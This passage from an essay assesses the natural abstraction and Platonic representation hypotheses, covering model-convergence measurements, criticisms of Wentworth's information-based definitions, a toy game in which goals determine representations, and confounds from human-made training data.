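You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the important contrast, at any scale, is between relationships and distances. To compare the large-scale structure of two models, they connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links (a minimum spanning tree) and counted the links the two trees shared. This overlap also rose with model ability after they corrected for chance. When they required the lengths of the shared links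 to agree as well, the trend weakened and eventually flattened.

Overlap between minimum spanning trees partly measures local structure, because each tree always contains the link from every item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. The distance requirement also becomes extremely strict. At the middle setting, a shared link whose length differs by 1% between models counts for only 0.37, and at the strictest setting it counts for practically nothing. Two models could therefore fail that test and still agree closely by any ordinary standard.

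Even with these reservations, the re-tests favour modest convergence. Models trained on pictures and models trained on text agree on many broad relationships, but the evidence that they agree on fine detail is much weaker. This is consistent with broad categories being easier to discover than narrow ones. The re-tests don't establish what the models are converging on, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on this. The paper also stresses that similarity scores depend on the test data as well as the models.

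### Do the learner's needs decide?

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that learners agree because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept *blue*, even in blue surroundings. A system with unlimited memory may not need abstractions, since it could store the right response to every situation. Even systems with the same equipment and inputs may have different goals.

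A small game illustrates the last point. An agent moves around a board of 36 black or white squares and can change their colours. One agent earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. A second earns them for making a white border around a black centre. If both must use short programs, the first will probably represent the halves and the second the border and the centre, even though nothing about the board itself favours either division.

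One reply is that both divisions belong to the same set of natural abstractions, and a learner with other needs could quickly learn either. If both agents play on one board, each may have to learn the other's division to predict what will happen. But there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, ways to divide this board into two labelled regions, and each would be useful under some reward. The set is small only if realistic goals keep requiring the same few divisions. This may be true in the physical world, because many goals depend on whether something is solid, edible or alive. That claim is about goals as well as the world, and experiments on photographs hardly test it.

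The pixel-trained networks resemble the agents in this game because their feedback made an otherwise odd division worth learning. In Lindsay and colleagues' simulated rodent, the task also strongly shaped the representation. The hypothesis can accommodate both cases if it is restricted to learners with broad needs. A network that has to classify photographs by brightness has very narrow needs, so its failure to find *dog* isn't surprising. But a network trained on eight broad classes has narrow needs too, so defenders can't count its success as evidence while excusing the brightness network's failure.

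### Objections to the mathematics

Another criticism of the theory is that it defines abstractions in terms of information, which can be present in a form that is practically impossible to use. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but recovering it without the key can take an impractical amount of computing power. Similarly, two networks could both contain information about a pet's species but represent it so differently that no simple probe would find it in both. Wentworth has accepted this criticism and describes the encoding of abstractions as a main subject for further work.

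The RSA scores used to compare networks with people depend entirely on how a network encodes its information. The theorem about natural latents doesn't predict that encoding, so the scores can neither confirm nor refute the theorem.

The definitions also depend on how one divides the world into observations. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. Either position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. If the particles are instead described by their midpoint and the distance between them, the midpoint still reveals the side but the distance doesn't, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replies that physics gives a preferred division, because things mostly affect what is near them. This works fairly well for patches of a photograph, but less well for words or chess positions, where it isn't obvious which pieces should count as separate observations.

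An older objection was that the main results held only at infinite distances, while people use concepts at ordinary distances. Wentworth and Lorell have largely answered this, since their theorems apply to finite sets of observations and include explicit margins of error. AISafety.info still describes the theory as too undeveloped to predict what superhuman systems will do, and the hypothesis as lacking a good technical definition.

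Direct experiments have also been slow to appear, and most of the relevant evidence so far comes from researchers who were testing something else. In 2021, Wentworth announced a plan to build a tool that would measure the abstractions in an environment, so that researchers could check whether learners find them. Two years later, critics noted that no major test had followed. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online overview of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of only one to ten people work on the topic full time.

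### Agreement through human-made data

The most awkward problem for the hypothesis is that nearly all the models in these comparisons learned from things people made. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect broad agreement between vision and language models because their internet data overlaps. Text and captions both contain human categories.

Human concepts still shape a network's training images when labels and captions are removed. People photograph things they find interesting and usually place them near the middle of the frame. ImageNet's collectors also searched for pictures by noun. A self-supervised network trained on such a collection gets no category names, but people have already chosen and framed its images around objects they can name. The success of coarse classes derived from DINOv3 therefore doesn't show that those classes are natural in Wentworth's sense. The same doubt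 applies to Chen and Bonner's universal dimensions, which could partly reflect what people like to photograph.

One reasonable reply is that people and their products are part of the world, so a concept that shapes billions of photographs and documents is useful for predicting them. An AI system trained on human data may share human concepts for this reason, and anyone who mainly wants to understand that system may not care why the concepts match. But this reply does not support the more ambitious claim, made by AISafety.info, that the hypothesis applies even to aliens. Agreement among models trained on the same internet is very weak evidence about which concepts aliens would use.

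AlphaZero learned without human games, so it avoids the problem better than any vision model. It still learned chess concepts that people use, which supports the hypothesis. It also learned ideas that are rare in human play, which is consistent with there being more natural abstractions than people have found. But AlphaZero and human players share the same goal in the same game, so their agreement is weak evidence about concepts such as *furniture*.

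A better test for vision would use recordings that nobody framed, such as video from a robot moving through forests, streets and houses. The coarse signal could come from events instead of people, such as whether a thing moves by itself or blocks the robot's path. Researchers could then compare the network's groupings with human judgments, separately for broad groups and for distinctions within them. If the network still grouped dogs with cats and chairs with tables, human labels and photography could not be the reason. The network's design might still explain the result, because engineers have spent years choosing designs that do well on human categories. The test would therefore also need untrained networks of the same design as a control.
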